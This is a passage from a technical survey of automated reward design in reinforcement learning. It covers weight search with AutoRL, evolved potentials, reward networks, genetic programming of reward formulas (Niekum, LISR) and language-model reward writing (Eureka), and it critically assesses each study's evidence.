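Faust and colleagues ran this kind of search with a system called AutoRL on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Ant, Walker and Humanoid, a simulated four-legged, two-legged or human-shaped body has to travel. In Humanoid Standup, the human-shaped body has to get up from the ground. Each task has a standard, hand-tuned reward that combines a term for achievement (speed, or height in Standup), a survival bonus, a penalty for using the motors and, except in Walker, a penalty for hard impacts. AutoRL kept these terms and searched for new weights.

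The experiments used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic). SAC reuses stored experience and rewards the agent for varying its actions. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, so it took about ten times as long as training a single agent. Each agent's fitness was measured over 50 test episodes after training.

AutoRL chooses new candidates in an unusual way for a method that its designers call evolutionary. The first 100 sets of weights are random. Whenever an agent finishes training, the system adds its weights and fitness to a record of all results so far, and a Gaussian-process bandit uses the whole record to pick the next set. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the fitness of an untried set of weights from the results of similar ones, and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. A common form of the bandit then picks the weights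 θ with the highest value of

μ(θ) + k σ(θ)

where μ is the predicted fitness, σ is the uncertainty and k sets the value of trying something uncertain. With k = 1, a set with a prediction of 8 ± 4 beats one with a prediction of 10 ± 1. There are no parents, and neither mutation nor crossover takes place. The word "evolutionary" fits the population of trained agents and the selection of the best one, but not the operator that makes new candidates.

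Faust and colleagues also used the same optimisation software to tune the learner's settings, such as learning rate and discount factor, while keeping the standard reward. AutoRL instead kept the default settings and changed the reward weights. When fitness was distance or height, AutoRL with SAC beat the tuned settings on all four tasks. The gain was small on the simpler tasks and 489% on Humanoid, where the best agent scored almost six times as high. With PPO, AutoRL beat the tuned settings only on Walker and Humanoid. Faust and colleagues also report a 64% gain on Humanoid, which appears to be the PPO figure. Both kinds of tuning always beat the default settings with the standard reward, but this is a weaker test because the best of up to 1,000 agents will owe part of its score to luck. Comparing the two kinds of tuning is fairer because both had the same training budget.

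These results are a good reason to tune the reward before the learner on a task like Humanoid. They don't show how much tuning the reward would help a learner that already has good settings, because no agent was trained with both a tuned reward and tuned learner settings.

The winning weights for Humanoid, with distance as the fitness, were:

| Term | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.91 | 0.19 |
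| Motor cost | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Impact cost | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Survival bonus | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Relative to the impact cost, speed counts for more than ten times as much in the SAC reward as in the PPO reward. This would be expected if the best reward depends on the learner, but a single winner from each search is weak evidence because many different weights may do about equally well. The small survival bonus is more consistent, since it was also between 0.02 and 0.09 in the two Humanoid searches that used a different fitness. This may be because a large bonus makes standing still too attractive, as it does with the fourth genome above.

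That different fitness was the standard return, the total an agent earns under the original hand-tuned reward. Faust and colleagues found that, on most tasks, agents that AutoRL selected for distance or height did about as well as those it selected for the standard return, whichever measure was used to compare them. On Humanoid, the agents selected for distance travelled farthest with both learners. So a designer may be able to give the outer loop one simple measure instead of balancing four terms by hand.

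Videos showed differences between the agents that were not visible in their scores. In Humanoid Standup, the SAC agent that AutoRL selected for the standard return was the only one that stood up completely, but it then fell over, jumped up again and repeated the cycle. The agent selected for height rose steadily to a crouch just above kneeling and stayed there. Neither behavior is what most people mean by standing up, but both are reasonable results of the selection, because neither fitness directly measures whether the robot stands upright and stays there.

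A fitness that counted only full success would have avoided this, but it would have made the search harder. Standing up means reaching a height of about 1.4 metres, which few agents managed. Many levelled off at around 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably after learning to sit up or to rise onto one knee. Under a pass-or-fail fitness all of these agents would score zero, so the outer loop would have no basis for choosing between their reward weights, much as a sparse reward gives an agent little to learn from.

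### Potentials and learner settings

Weights on a few terms can only strengthen or weaken existing signals. A potential function gives the search finer control, because every state can have its own value. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and colleagues (2008) evolved a potential together with the learner's settings. Elfwing's thesis, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), contains an earlier version of the work, explains the encoding and summarizes the results.

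When there are too many states to list, the potential needs a compact formula. A standard kind is a weighted sum:

Φ(s) = v₁φ₁(s) + v₂φ₂(s) + … + v_K φ_K(s)

Each φ is a fixed function that is large in one region of the state space and close to zero elsewhere, so each v is roughly the potential of one region. The shaping term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), as in the shaping theorem. The genome contains the numbers that define Φ, followed by the learner's meta-parameters, all as real numbers. There are four meta-parameters:

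- the learning rate α;
- the discount factor γ;
- the trace decay λ, which sets how much of each correction the learner also applies to the states and actions that came before;
- the temperature τ, which sets how random the agent's choices are.

The agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). If one action's Q-value is 0.1 higher than another's, the agent chooses it about 2.7 times as often when τ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when τ is 0.01. As τ approaches zero, the agent becomes greedy. If a setting should change during training, the genome holds the constants of the formula that changes it, such as a starting value and a decay rate.

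One of the two test tasks was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to get out of a valley but its engine is too weak to drive straight up the slope. It must first back up the opposite side to gain speed. The obvious potential, closeness to the exit, is a poor guide because it gives a negative shaping reward for backing up. A good potential has to account for speed as well as position, and the right balance is hard to guess.

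The best evolved solution improved initial performance by a factor of more than 10 and sped up convergence to a reliable policy by a factor of more than 60. These figures describe the best solution rather than a typical one, and they exclude the training used in the search. They also combine the effects of the potential and the learner settings, so the contribution of shaping alone is unknown.

The evolved settings suggest that much of the agents' success came from the potential. The agents became greedy very early in the search, and the best solutions had a small λ. Elfwing explains the loss of randomness using the reward horizon, a concept from earlier theoretical work that means the number of decisions an agent makes before it gets accurate feedback. With a reward only at the goal, the horizon is the length of the whole task. If the potential equals the optimal value function, the horizon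 is one step, because every mistake gets a negative reward immediately. An agent with such a potential doesn't need random actions to find the goal and has little use for passing corrections back to earlier steps.

A second experiment showed the same pattern. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and colleagues simulated a small colony of robots that had to find batteries and meet other robots to reproduce. Evolution set the potentials and meta-parameters for both behaviours. The temperature for each quickly fell to zero. Across 20 runs, the populations that mated more often also had smaller values of λ. Elfwing takes more frequent mating as a sign of better shaping. The correlation was highly significant, but it can't show which caused the other.

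The other test task was foraging with a Cyber Rodent, a two-wheeled, 1.75 kg robot with a camera and a magnetic jaw for picking up battery packs. Evolution took place in simulation. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, a later study with the same simulated robots, explains that running hundreds of generations on hardware is not feasible. Elfwing and colleagues then moved the best potential and meta-parameters to a real robot, which used them to learn the task.

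The robot's learning did not differ significantly from learning in simulation. Elfwing suggests that the method could help bridge the gap between idealised simulations and real machines. The idea makes sense, because the robot inherits advice about which situations are promising and works out the movements from its own experience, rather than inheriting a finished policy that depends on the simulator's exact friction and camera noise. But the evidence is modest. The project had four of these robots, and in a small test a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

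A search limited to potentials keeps the theorem's protection against habits such as riding in circles. This is useful when the fitness score comes from only a few test episodes, because an undesirable habit might not appear in them. The search space is also much smaller. In a world with 100 states and 3 actions, a potential needs 100 numbers, while a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state needs 100 × 3 × 100 = 30,000.

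The theorem's protection does not cover a search that also sets γ. The theorem compares rewards under one discount factor, and changing the discount factor can change the optimal policy by itself. Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 1 in 10 steps or a reward of 2 in 50 steps. With γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth more (1.21 against 0.90), but with γ = 0.9 it is worth less (0.01 against 0.35). This does no harm in mountain car, because with a single goal the quickest way out is best under any discount factor between 0 and 1. But in a task with several possible goals, the search could change which goal the agent aims for without changing the reward.

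What the search gives up is the permanent change of reward that, as Singh and colleagues argued, an agent with limited abilities may need.

### Dropping the potential form

Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the potential form might be too strict. They let a neural network compute Φ and built four kinds of reward from it, where r is the task's own reward:

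| | Added to the task reward | Replacing the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Potential form | r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Free form | r + Φ(s′) | Φ(s′) |

Only the top left entry has the theorem's guarantee. In the top right entry, the agent's whole return is the telescoping sum from the background section, γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, all policies have the same return. The reward can favour some policies in the long run only if the network gives different potentials to different endings, which standard shaping forbids. The free forms instead give the agent Φ(s′) each time it enters a state, so it may do best by staying near a state with a high value.

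A neural network has far more weights than AutoRL's four, and crossover between two networks often produces nonsense, because the same behaviour can be stored in different places. Ferreira and colleagues used natural evolution strategies instead. The method keeps a single list of weights, ψ. In each round it makes n copies, adds random noise εᵢ with standard deviation σ to each copy, trains a new agent on each of the resulting rewards and obtains a score Fᵢ. Then it moves ψ towards the noise that scored well:

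ψ ← ψ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ)

Here α is the step size of the search, not the learning rate of the agent. Suppose ψ is a single weight of 0.5 and σ is 0.1. A copy at 0.6 scores 80 and a copy at 0.4 scores 60. The sum is 80 × 0.1 − 60 × 0.1 = 2, and dividing by 2 × 0.1 gives 10. With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves to 0.6. The search keeps none of the copies, but even the worst one helps determine the direction of the update.

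For the reward networks, Ferreira and colleagues scored speed of learning directly. The search minimises

(training steps until the agent solves the task) + w × max(0, C_sol − C_fin)

where C_sol is the score that counts as solving the task, C_fin is the agent's score at the end of training and w is a weight that the designer chooses. Suppose C_sol is 195 and w is 100. An agent that solves the task after 8,000 steps gets 8,000. One that stops at 10,000 steps with a score of 150 gets 10,000 + 100 × 45 = 14,500. Both scores in the formula come from the real task and not from the network's reward, so an agent that loiters to collect Φ will rank badly.

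Agents trained with the networks solved four test problems, ranging from a small grid with a cliff to HalfCheetah, a running robot in MuJoCo. They needed fewer training steps than agents that learned from the original reward. As with mountain car, that count leaves out the steps spent training the many other agents during the search for the network.

### Changing the reward during training

All the searches so far in this section train a new agent for every candidate. This is impractical when training one agent is a huge undertaking, as it was in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2018). The DeepMind agents in this paper played capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena, where two teams try to take each other's flag. Each agent saw only the pixels on its screen and its game points. The match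 result is a very sparse reward, so each agent also had its own internal reward for events such as capturing a flag.

According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each agent in the system learned to maximise its internal reward while population-based training adapted the internal rewards and the learner settings. This method trains the whole population at the same time and occasionally replaces a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one. The copy inherits the stronger agent's network, internal reward and settings, mutation slightly changes some of these numbers, and training continues. The outer loop therefore runs during training and never restarts from an untrained agent.

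The trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. In a survey, participants rated them as more collaborative than other people. These results reflect the whole system, which also included a varied population of training partners and a new network design that worked on two timescales, so the win rate alone doesn't show how much the evolved rewards contributed.

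Copying the network saves a lot of training, but it also means that a reward can survive because of skills the agent learned under an earlier reward. Suppose an agent learned to play from a reward for picking up the flag, and mutation has since reduced that reward to almost nothing. A new agent trained on the surviving reward might learn very little. This doesn't matter to a designer who only wants a good player, but one who wants to reuse the reward should first test it on untrained agents. The ordinary two-loop search does this automatically.

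Biologists would call this Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive what their parents learned. Elfwing cites earlier simulations in which it worked better than ordinary inheritance in a stable environment, but worse when the environment changed or individuals had very different experiences.

### A value for every step

The most open-ended list of numbers would have a separate entry for every time step. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, propose a general method in which mutation may change the reward at any step, but their experiment used a much smaller version. They tested it on the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles and the agent controls the right paddle. They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles and behind the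 agent's own paddle. A candidate reward gives 0 or 1 for each step the ball spends in each region, so there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates. The candidate 100, for instance, rewards the agent only while the ball is behind the opponent's paddle.

The learner was DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The search had three simultaneous goals: scoring points, losing points and keeping rallies going. After every million training steps, it tested each agent for 100,000 steps, removed the worst candidate for each goal and added two new ones. Testing the same agents against several goals reduces training because each agent needs to train only once.

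The winners were 100 for scoring, 000 for losing and 110 for long rallies. The next table gives averages over eight tests, after two to nine million training steps. For comparison, one agent received a reward of 1 only when it scored a point, and another acted at random.

| Reward | Points scored | Points lost | Rally measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| 110 | 180 | 370 | 187 |
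| 010 | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| 000 | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| 1 for each point scored | 361 | 560 | 112 |
| Random play | 64 | 981 | 96 |

For cooperation, the reward 110 was no better on average than the obvious choice, 010. Muszyński and colleagues call 110 a surprising choice because it also rewards the agent while the ball is behind the opponent. It was well ahead, at 253 to 181, when the search ended after eight million steps, but one million steps later 010 led by 229 to 223. The reward 000 also ranked first at losing by chance. An agent with no reward learns nothing, but several other signals also lost nearly every point. After eight million steps, 000 had lost 1,382 points and 101 had lost 1,380.

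The clearest benefit was that the agents learned to score more steadily. Candidate 100 gives a reward on every step that the ball spends behind the opponent, while the ordinary reward comes once per point. The agent with the ordinary reward scored slightly more on average, but after three million steps it scored nothing, because it kept its paddle near the bottom of the screen. At its final test, the agent with candidate 100 had scored 505 points and lost 385, while the other agent had scored 482 and lost 289. The fitness for "winning" counted only points scored, but the ordinary reward did better on the difference between points scored and lost.

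With eight candidates, the search could try them all, so the experiment shows little about how well mutation would work in the full method. If mutation could set the reward to 0 or 1 separately at each of 1,000 steps, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰¹. Most of these would also be useless in a second game, where the ball would be somewhere else at step 500. The screen regions avoid that problem because they tie the reward to what is happening in the game, but a person had to draw them.

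## Evolving formulas with genetic programming

When a candidate reward is a list of numbers, the designer decides which quantities count and how the formula combines them. In genetic programming, the search determines both. Each candidate is a whole formula, built at random from state variables, constants and operators, and evolution can change its structure as well as its numbers. The designer still chooses which variables and operators the search may use.

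### Rewards as trees

The usual way to store a formula is as an expression tree, which *DIGEST* (2026), a paper on fitting formulas to data, defines as a tree with operators at the internal nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. Take the walking robot again, with v for its speed, e for its effort and h for the height of its body in metres. Two possible rewards are:

```
Parent A: v − 0.6 × e          Parent B: v × min(h, 1)

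      −                              ×
     / \                            / \
    v   ×                          v   min
       / \                             / \
     0.6  e                           h   1
```

Parent A is the old weighted sum. Parent B pays for speed, but pays less if the body is lower than one metre.

*TinyverseGP* (2025), which presents a toolkit for comparing genetic programming systems, describes the two standard ways of making new trees. Subtree mutation replaces part of a tree with a new random subtree. Subtree crossover swaps parts between two trees. Below, mutation has replaced the leaf 0.6 in parent A with the random subtree e ÷ 2, and crossover has replaced the leaf v in parent A with a copy of parent B:

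```
Mutation: v − (e ÷ 2) × e      Crossover: v × min(h, 1) − 0.6 × e

      −                                −
     / \                             /   \
    v   ×                           ×     ×
       / \                         / \   / \
      ÷   e                       v  min 0.6 e
     / \                             / \
    e   2                           h   1
```

Suppose that a walking robot has v = 1, e = 1 and h = 1.2, while a robot in the middle of a dive has v = 2.5, e = 2 and h = 0.4. The rewards for one step are:

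| Formula | Walking | Diving |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Parent B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mutation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crossover | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Under parent A, a robot early in training gets more reward per step by throwing itself forward than by walking. The mutated formula removes this difference by penalising the square of the effort. The crossover formula favours walking because it multiplies speed by height. A weighted sum of speed, effort and height cannot favour walking in this way, because it rewards speed equally whether the robot is upright or falling.

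None of this reasoning takes place in the search. The operators cut and paste at random, and most of the results are useless.

### Division by zero, depth and bloat

A random operator can also produce a formula that is undefined in some states. Suppose mutation produces v ÷ e, speed per unit of effort. For a robot standing still, this is 0 ÷ 0. Genetic programming systems therefore use protected division, which returns a fixed number (1 in one system discussed below) whenever ordinary division fails.

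This keeps the program running, but it can create an unintended incentive. With v ÷ e as the reward, a robot that stands still without effort now gets 1 per step, as much as one that walks with v = 1 and e = 1. If it moves a joint slightly without going anywhere, it gets 0. The agent may learn to freeze, and the problem shows up in the search only as a poor fitness score.

Trees also tend to grow. *Task-Specific Activation Functions for Neuroevolution using Grammatical Evolution* (2025) defines bloat as an increase in program size with no matching improvement in fitness. For instance, the formula

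v − 0.6 × e + (h − h) × T

gives the same reward as parent A whatever the subtree T contains, because h − h is zero. One common explanation for bloat is that such dead parts protect the working parts. Parent A has five nodes, and a mutation at any of them will usually change the reward, often for the worse. If T has 20 nodes, the longer formula has 30, so two-thirds of random mutations fall inside T and do nothing. The children of the longer formula more often keep their parent's fitness, and over many generations the population fills up with formulas like it.

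In reward search, the extra arithmetic takes little compute compared with training an agent. But each mutation inside T that leaves the reward unchanged wastes a complete training run, because the search treats the child as a new formula and trains another agent on the same reward.

The simplest remedy is to limit tree depth. With three layers of two-input operators, a tree can have at most seven operators and eight leaves. But a strict limit also excludes useful formulas. The squared distance between two points takes three layers (subtract, square, add), so the obvious formula for progress, which subtracts one squared distance from another, needs a fourth. Another remedy is a grammar that specifies which formulas the search may build. A grammar can restrict the search more selectively, but writing a good one requires knowledge of the task.

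### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

Niekum tested genetic programming on Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water task for which Singh, Lewis and Barto had searched reward functions by brute force. The grid is the same as in Boxes. Food and water are in different corners, which allows 12 arrangements, and the arrangement stays fixed for an agent's lifetime. Drinking removes the agent's thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 at each later step. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and eating removes its hunger for one step, which adds 1 to fitness.

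Singh and colleagues had tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 0.5 when it was neither and 1.0 when it was only thirsty. When the agent is hungry, the small extra penalty for thirst gives it a reason to drink before it has learned that drinking lets it eat later.

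A larger thirst penalty makes agents drink too much because it makes a drink worth more than a meal. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so with a penalty of 0.04 per step it is worth about 0.37 after discounting, less than the 0.51 that a meal adds. With a penalty of 0.4 per step, one drink would be worth more than seven meals. Reinforcement learning practitioners had also struggled to write good rewards for this grid, which is why *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used it for a study with 11 people.

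Niekum used PushGP, which evolves programs in a language called Push. A Push program keeps its intermediate results on a stack. For example, the program "thirst, −0.04, ×" puts the thirst value (1 or 0) on the stack, adds −0.04, and replaces both with their product. An instruction does nothing if the stack holds too few numbers for it, so any random sequence of instructions will run. In principle, PushGP can search all computable functions. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), a longer study of the same grid, used only floating-point numbers, which made its version of PushGP much like ordinary genetic programming with trees.

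In Niekum's first experiments, the evolved reward depended only on hunger and thirst, the same two inputs used in the brute-force search. Agents trained on it achieved higher fitness than those trained on either the fitness-based reward or the best of the 3,240 brute-force rewards. Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so a formula has no advantage here over a table of four values. Niekum attributes the gain to precision, because evolution could produce any value while the brute-force search was limited to a coarse list.

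The second experiment added the agent's x and y position as inputs. A table would now need a value for each of 36 × 4 = 144 states. Even with only two possible values per state, there would be 2¹⁴⁴ tables, or about 2 × 10⁴³, far too many to try. A formula doesn't have to grow with the number of states. The search with four inputs lagged behind the search with two for about ten generations, then overtook it and ended with a slightly better reward. Position may help because food and water are always in corners, even though they move between lifetimes, and a formula could use that.

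Niekum also added inputs that were pure noise, random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Two or even four of them slowed progress relatively little. A reward that depends on random numbers is itself noisy and harder to learn from, so selection directly favors formulas that leave them out. An irrelevant input that happens to be correlated with success would be a harder test. These early results come from a two-page paper that does not give the number of runs, so they show that the approach can work but not how reliably.

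### Why short and changing lives benefit more

In the longer study, Niekum and colleagues added the evolved formula to the usual reward instead of replacing it. A formula that always returns zero then reproduces the usual reward, so the search has a safe starting point. When the environment stayed the same throughout an agent's life, the improvement in fitness was statistically significant but slight. The improvement was larger when the environment changed during an agent's life, and when agents had short lives.

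This is what one would expect if the evolved formula mainly speeds up learning. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 steps to learn where to eat and drink with the usual reward, but only 5,000 with the evolved one, and that afterwards both agents score 0.1 per step. Their total fitness is:

| Life of the agent | Usual reward | Evolved reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 steps, nothing changes | 6,500 | 7,000 | 8% |
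| 15,000 steps, nothing changes | 500 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 75,000 steps, food and water move every 15,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 100% |

In a long and stable life, the agent learns once, and after that both rewards work equally well. The head start from the faster reward is then a small part of the total, whereas in a short life it is half. If the world changes, the agent has to learn again, and the faster reward helps each time (assuming, for simplicity, that relearning takes as long as learning did).

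The calculation leaves out any permanent benefit from a reward that changes the agent's final policy. Such a benefit would also appear in long, stable lifetimes, but the gain there was slight, which suggests that the benefit was small in Hungry-Thirsty. This is plausible because the Q-learning agent observes its position, hunger and thirst, which is all it needs to find a good policy eventually.

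### LISR: reward trees for neural networks

In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to larger tasks and neural-network agents. Niekum had searched for reward functions in this way ten years earlier with a Q-table, though Sheikh and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt. Their method, LISR, evolves reward trees alongside a second population of neural-network policies that do not learn from any reward.

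A tree takes the agent's observations and returns one number. It can use 17 operators, including the usual arithmetic, sine and cosine, maximum and minimum, a test for negative numbers, and a gate that returns one of two inputs depending on a third. Trees are limited to three layers, but they can still be fairly large because some operators take several inputs. One evolved reward for the game PixelCopter used 22 operations.

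Each tree belongs to a learner with its own neural networks. The learner is SAC on continuous control tasks and Maxmin DQN on games. Maxmin DQN is a variant of DQN that uses several estimates of each action's value to avoid overestimating it. One generation goes as follows.

1. Every policy in the second population plays an episode. Its fitness is the sum of the environment's rewards over that episode. A shared replay buffer, a store of up to a million past steps, records each step.
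2. The fittest of these policies survive unchanged. Tournament selection, crossover and mutation of the network weights produce the others.
3. Every learner draws a random batch of steps from the shared buffer, calculates a reward for each with its own tree, and updates its networks to collect more of that reward.
4. Every learner then plays an episode too. LISR scores it in the same way as the evolved policies and adds its steps to the buffer.
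5. The trees of the best learners survive. Selection, crossover and mutation of trees produce the rest.
6. LISR ranks all the policies together and names the best one champion.

The shared buffer works because each tree can compute its own reward for any stored step, including one from an agent trained with a different reward. If the robot's dive were in the buffer, a learner using parent A would score it +1.3, and a learner using the crossover formula would score it −0.2.

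Unlike the standard two-loop search, LISR's published pseudo-code initializes the learners' networks only once, and later generations change the trees but keep training the same networks. A tree's score therefore depends partly on what its learner learned under earlier trees, and partly on what the evolved policies put in the buffer. As with the capture-the-flag agents, a surviving reward might not be able to train a new agent by itself.

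### Results on robots and games

In the MuJoCo tests, Sheikh and colleagues used a total population of 50, five random seeds and 150 million frames per run. They trained agents on the games for 50 million frames, or 30 million for Catcher. They compared LISR with evolved policies alone, symbolic rewards alone, and a curiosity method that adds a bonus for surprising events to the environment's own reward.

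| Task | Evolved policies alone | Symbolic rewards alone | Curiosity | LISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper | Learned, but well behind LISR | Failed | Failed | Best |
| Swimmer | Solved, slightly faster than LISR | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| LunarLander, Amidar | Behind LISR | Behind LISR | Worst | Best |
| PixelCopter | Behind LISR | Solved | Worst | Solved |
| Catcher | Behind LISR | Solved | Level with LISR | Solved |

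The entries for symbolic rewards alone on the games follow the paper's text. In a figure caption, Sheikh and colleagues instead report that these rewards solved LunarLander and Amidar, the two games they group as Atari, so it is not certain which two games the rewards solved.

LISR also played short scenes in Google Research Football, a football simulator. In two of them, one player has to score in an empty goal. LISR, IMPALA (an established learning system) and evolved policies alone all managed this within five million steps, so these scenes can't be used to judge whether the trees helped. In the harder scene, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, and LISR controlled either one or two of the attackers. IMPALA did better in both versions, though LISR was not far behind. IMPALA had the advantage of a dense reward for moving the ball towards the goal, which LISR received only as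 part of a total at the end of each episode.

### What the trees contributed

Sheikh and colleagues argue that the reward learners are the main difference between LISR and evolved policies alone, so LISR's lead on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper must come from the symbolic rewards. The pseudo-code supports the first claim. The evolved policies add to the shared buffer but never learn from it, so the reward learners could not have improved them. LISR also had fewer evolved policies than the comparison runs, where evolved policies filled all 50 places. LISR's champions on these three tasks were therefore probably reward learners.

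But the same kind of learner failed on all four MuJoCo tasks without the evolved policies. The evolved policies probably found some useful movement by chance and stored it in the buffer, and the learners then improved on it much faster than mutation could. If so, the tasks required both populations, because the trees could not make up for a lack of good first examples.

The experiments do not show how much depended on evolving the trees, because each reward learner combines an evolved formula with gradient-based training. They lack a control population of the same learners with random trees that never change.

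The control matters because a very simple formula may be enough. In Hopper and Ant, an episode ends early if the robot falls or leaves a safe range, so a reward of 1 on every step already teaches it to stay up. PixelCopter ends when the helicopter hits something, and Catcher ends after a few missed catches. A tree whose output is always positive would suit both games, and random search might produce one in the first generation. Symbolic rewards alone succeeded on these games, which is the best evidence that the trees can guide an agent without help, but it doesn't show that finding them took generations of mutation and crossover. Gulčíková later included random formulas as a control in a study of CartPole, a simple balancing task.

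On the MuJoCo tasks, the feedback to the outer loop was less sparse than "one number per episode" may suggest, because that number is the sum of a dense, hand-written reward. A robot that travels a little farther gets a slightly higher score, so selection can improve candidates gradually, which a pass-or-fail fitness would not allow. LISR therefore still needs someone to write a dense reward, even though the learner does not receive it at each step.

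### Was curiosity a fair comparison?

The curiosity method trains neural networks to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent when the prediction is poor. It had already done well in video games where the agent must explore to find a reward. Sheikh and colleagues combined it with SAC for the robot tasks and tried several learning rates. They also gave it the environment's dense reward on every step, so in principle it had more information than LISR.

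It still failed on all four MuJoCo tasks. This is surprising because SAC normally learns to run or hop from the same dense reward within a few million steps, without a curiosity bonus. Either the bonus outweighed the task reward or something was wrong with the combination. The first thing to check would be the size of the bonus relative to the task reward, which the published settings do not include.

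A run of SAC on the dense reward alone would have settled the question, but the comparison doesn't include one. Without it, LISR's large lead over curiosity on these tasks is weak evidence for symbolic rewards, because LISR beat a method that had somehow lost the ability to use a good reward. On Catcher, where curiosity did work, the two methods tied. Sheikh and colleagues list as a drawback that LISR needs more experience than established methods such as SAC, which they attribute to the search for a reward.

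### Reward formulas in 2025 and 2026

Evolving formulas has remained a small field partly because it takes so much computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left direct symbolic search out of its experiments for this reason. It cites the search that found Lion, a formula for training neural networks. A single run of that search took 30,000 evaluations, even though it started from hand-made formulas. If each evaluation were a three-million-step training run like those on the 9×9 grid, 30,000 of them would take 90 billion steps.

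Formulas are also awkward to evaluate in parallel. A graphics processor can evaluate a whole population at once when the candidates differ only in their weights, because each one performs the same calculation with different numbers. Formulas with different structures require different calculations, so running them together loses much of this advantage.

Recent projects have kept parts of the approach but changed what evolves or how new candidates are generated. *Optimizing potential-based reward automata in partially observable reinforcement learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evolves small state machines instead of formulas. A state machine can track past events, such as whether the agent has picked up a key, and so give different rewards in situations that look identical. The search favours machines that predict future observations well and have a simple structure, so its objective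 includes a penalty for size, whereas LISR uses a fixed limit. In seven grid worlds where the agent could see only part of its surroundings, the method learned faster and collected more reward than earlier methods based on state machines.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) still writes rewards as arithmetic expressions over a fixed set of building blocks, but it replaces random mutation and crossover with a trained model that proposes the expressions. Most recent work instead has a language model write the reward as Python code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) brings 14 published methods for automated reward design into one benchmark. In the loop it describes, a language model or vision-language model proposes the candidates, usually from a task description and often from the simulator's source code as well.

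## Evolving reward code with language models

Genetic programming changes its formulas at random. A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text and code, can perform mutation and crossover with much more information. Its prompt can describe the task, list the simulator's variables, and include earlier reward functions with a training log for each. The model then writes a new reward function as a short Python program. The rest of the outer loop is the same.

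Random starting formulas seldom make sense, but a language model trained on plenty of robotics code will usually write something like "hand close to object, object close to target" on its first attempt. The search can also use training logs to guide revision, for example by prompting the model to rewrite a term that stayed at the same value throughout training. Because the model can write any code, it can add a kind of term that neither parent had, such as a bonus that applies only near the target. The drawbacks are that some programs crash, and that candidates resemble each other because they all come from one model.

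### Eureka

*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the loop for evolving reward code that most later systems build on. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-4.

1. The prompt contains a description of the task, the part of the simulator's source code that defines its state and action variables, and general advice about writing rewards. It leaves out any existing reward code.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each must return its total and the separate value of every term.
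3. An agent trains on each reward with PPO.
4. The search measures each agent's fitness and picks the best of the 16 rewards.
5. A script turns the training log for that reward into text, listing the value of every term and the fitness at intervals during training. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.
6. The next prompt contains the best reward, its reflection and a request for an improved version.

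Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, each with five rounds of 16 drafts, so each final reward was the best of up to 400 candidates. With 16 drafts in a round, at least one will probably run without crashing. If 70% of drafts crash and the crashes are independent, the chance that all 16 crash is 0.7¹⁶, or 0.3%. In every environment, at least one draft in the first round ran.

The reflection matters because fitness is a single number and doesn't show which term to change. When Ma and colleagues used only fitness as feedback, the average human-normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots.

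In one of their examples, a robot hand has to turn an object. GPT-4's first draft added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which would have rewarded the agent for keeping its fingers away. The revised version has a term that grows as the fingers get closer. It also raises a constant from 20 to 30 and adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Oddly, the penalty's formula, exp(−5 × (spin − 0.5)), is largest just above the allowed speed and almost zero for a very fast spin.

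Niekum evolved whole reward formulas 13 years before Eureka. Ma and colleagues cite this work but describe earlier evolutionary searches as limited to the parameters of a given template, which is true of AutoRL but not of Niekum's search. Eureka added a way of proposing formulas that uses knowledge of the task and feedback from training.

### A reward for lifting a pot

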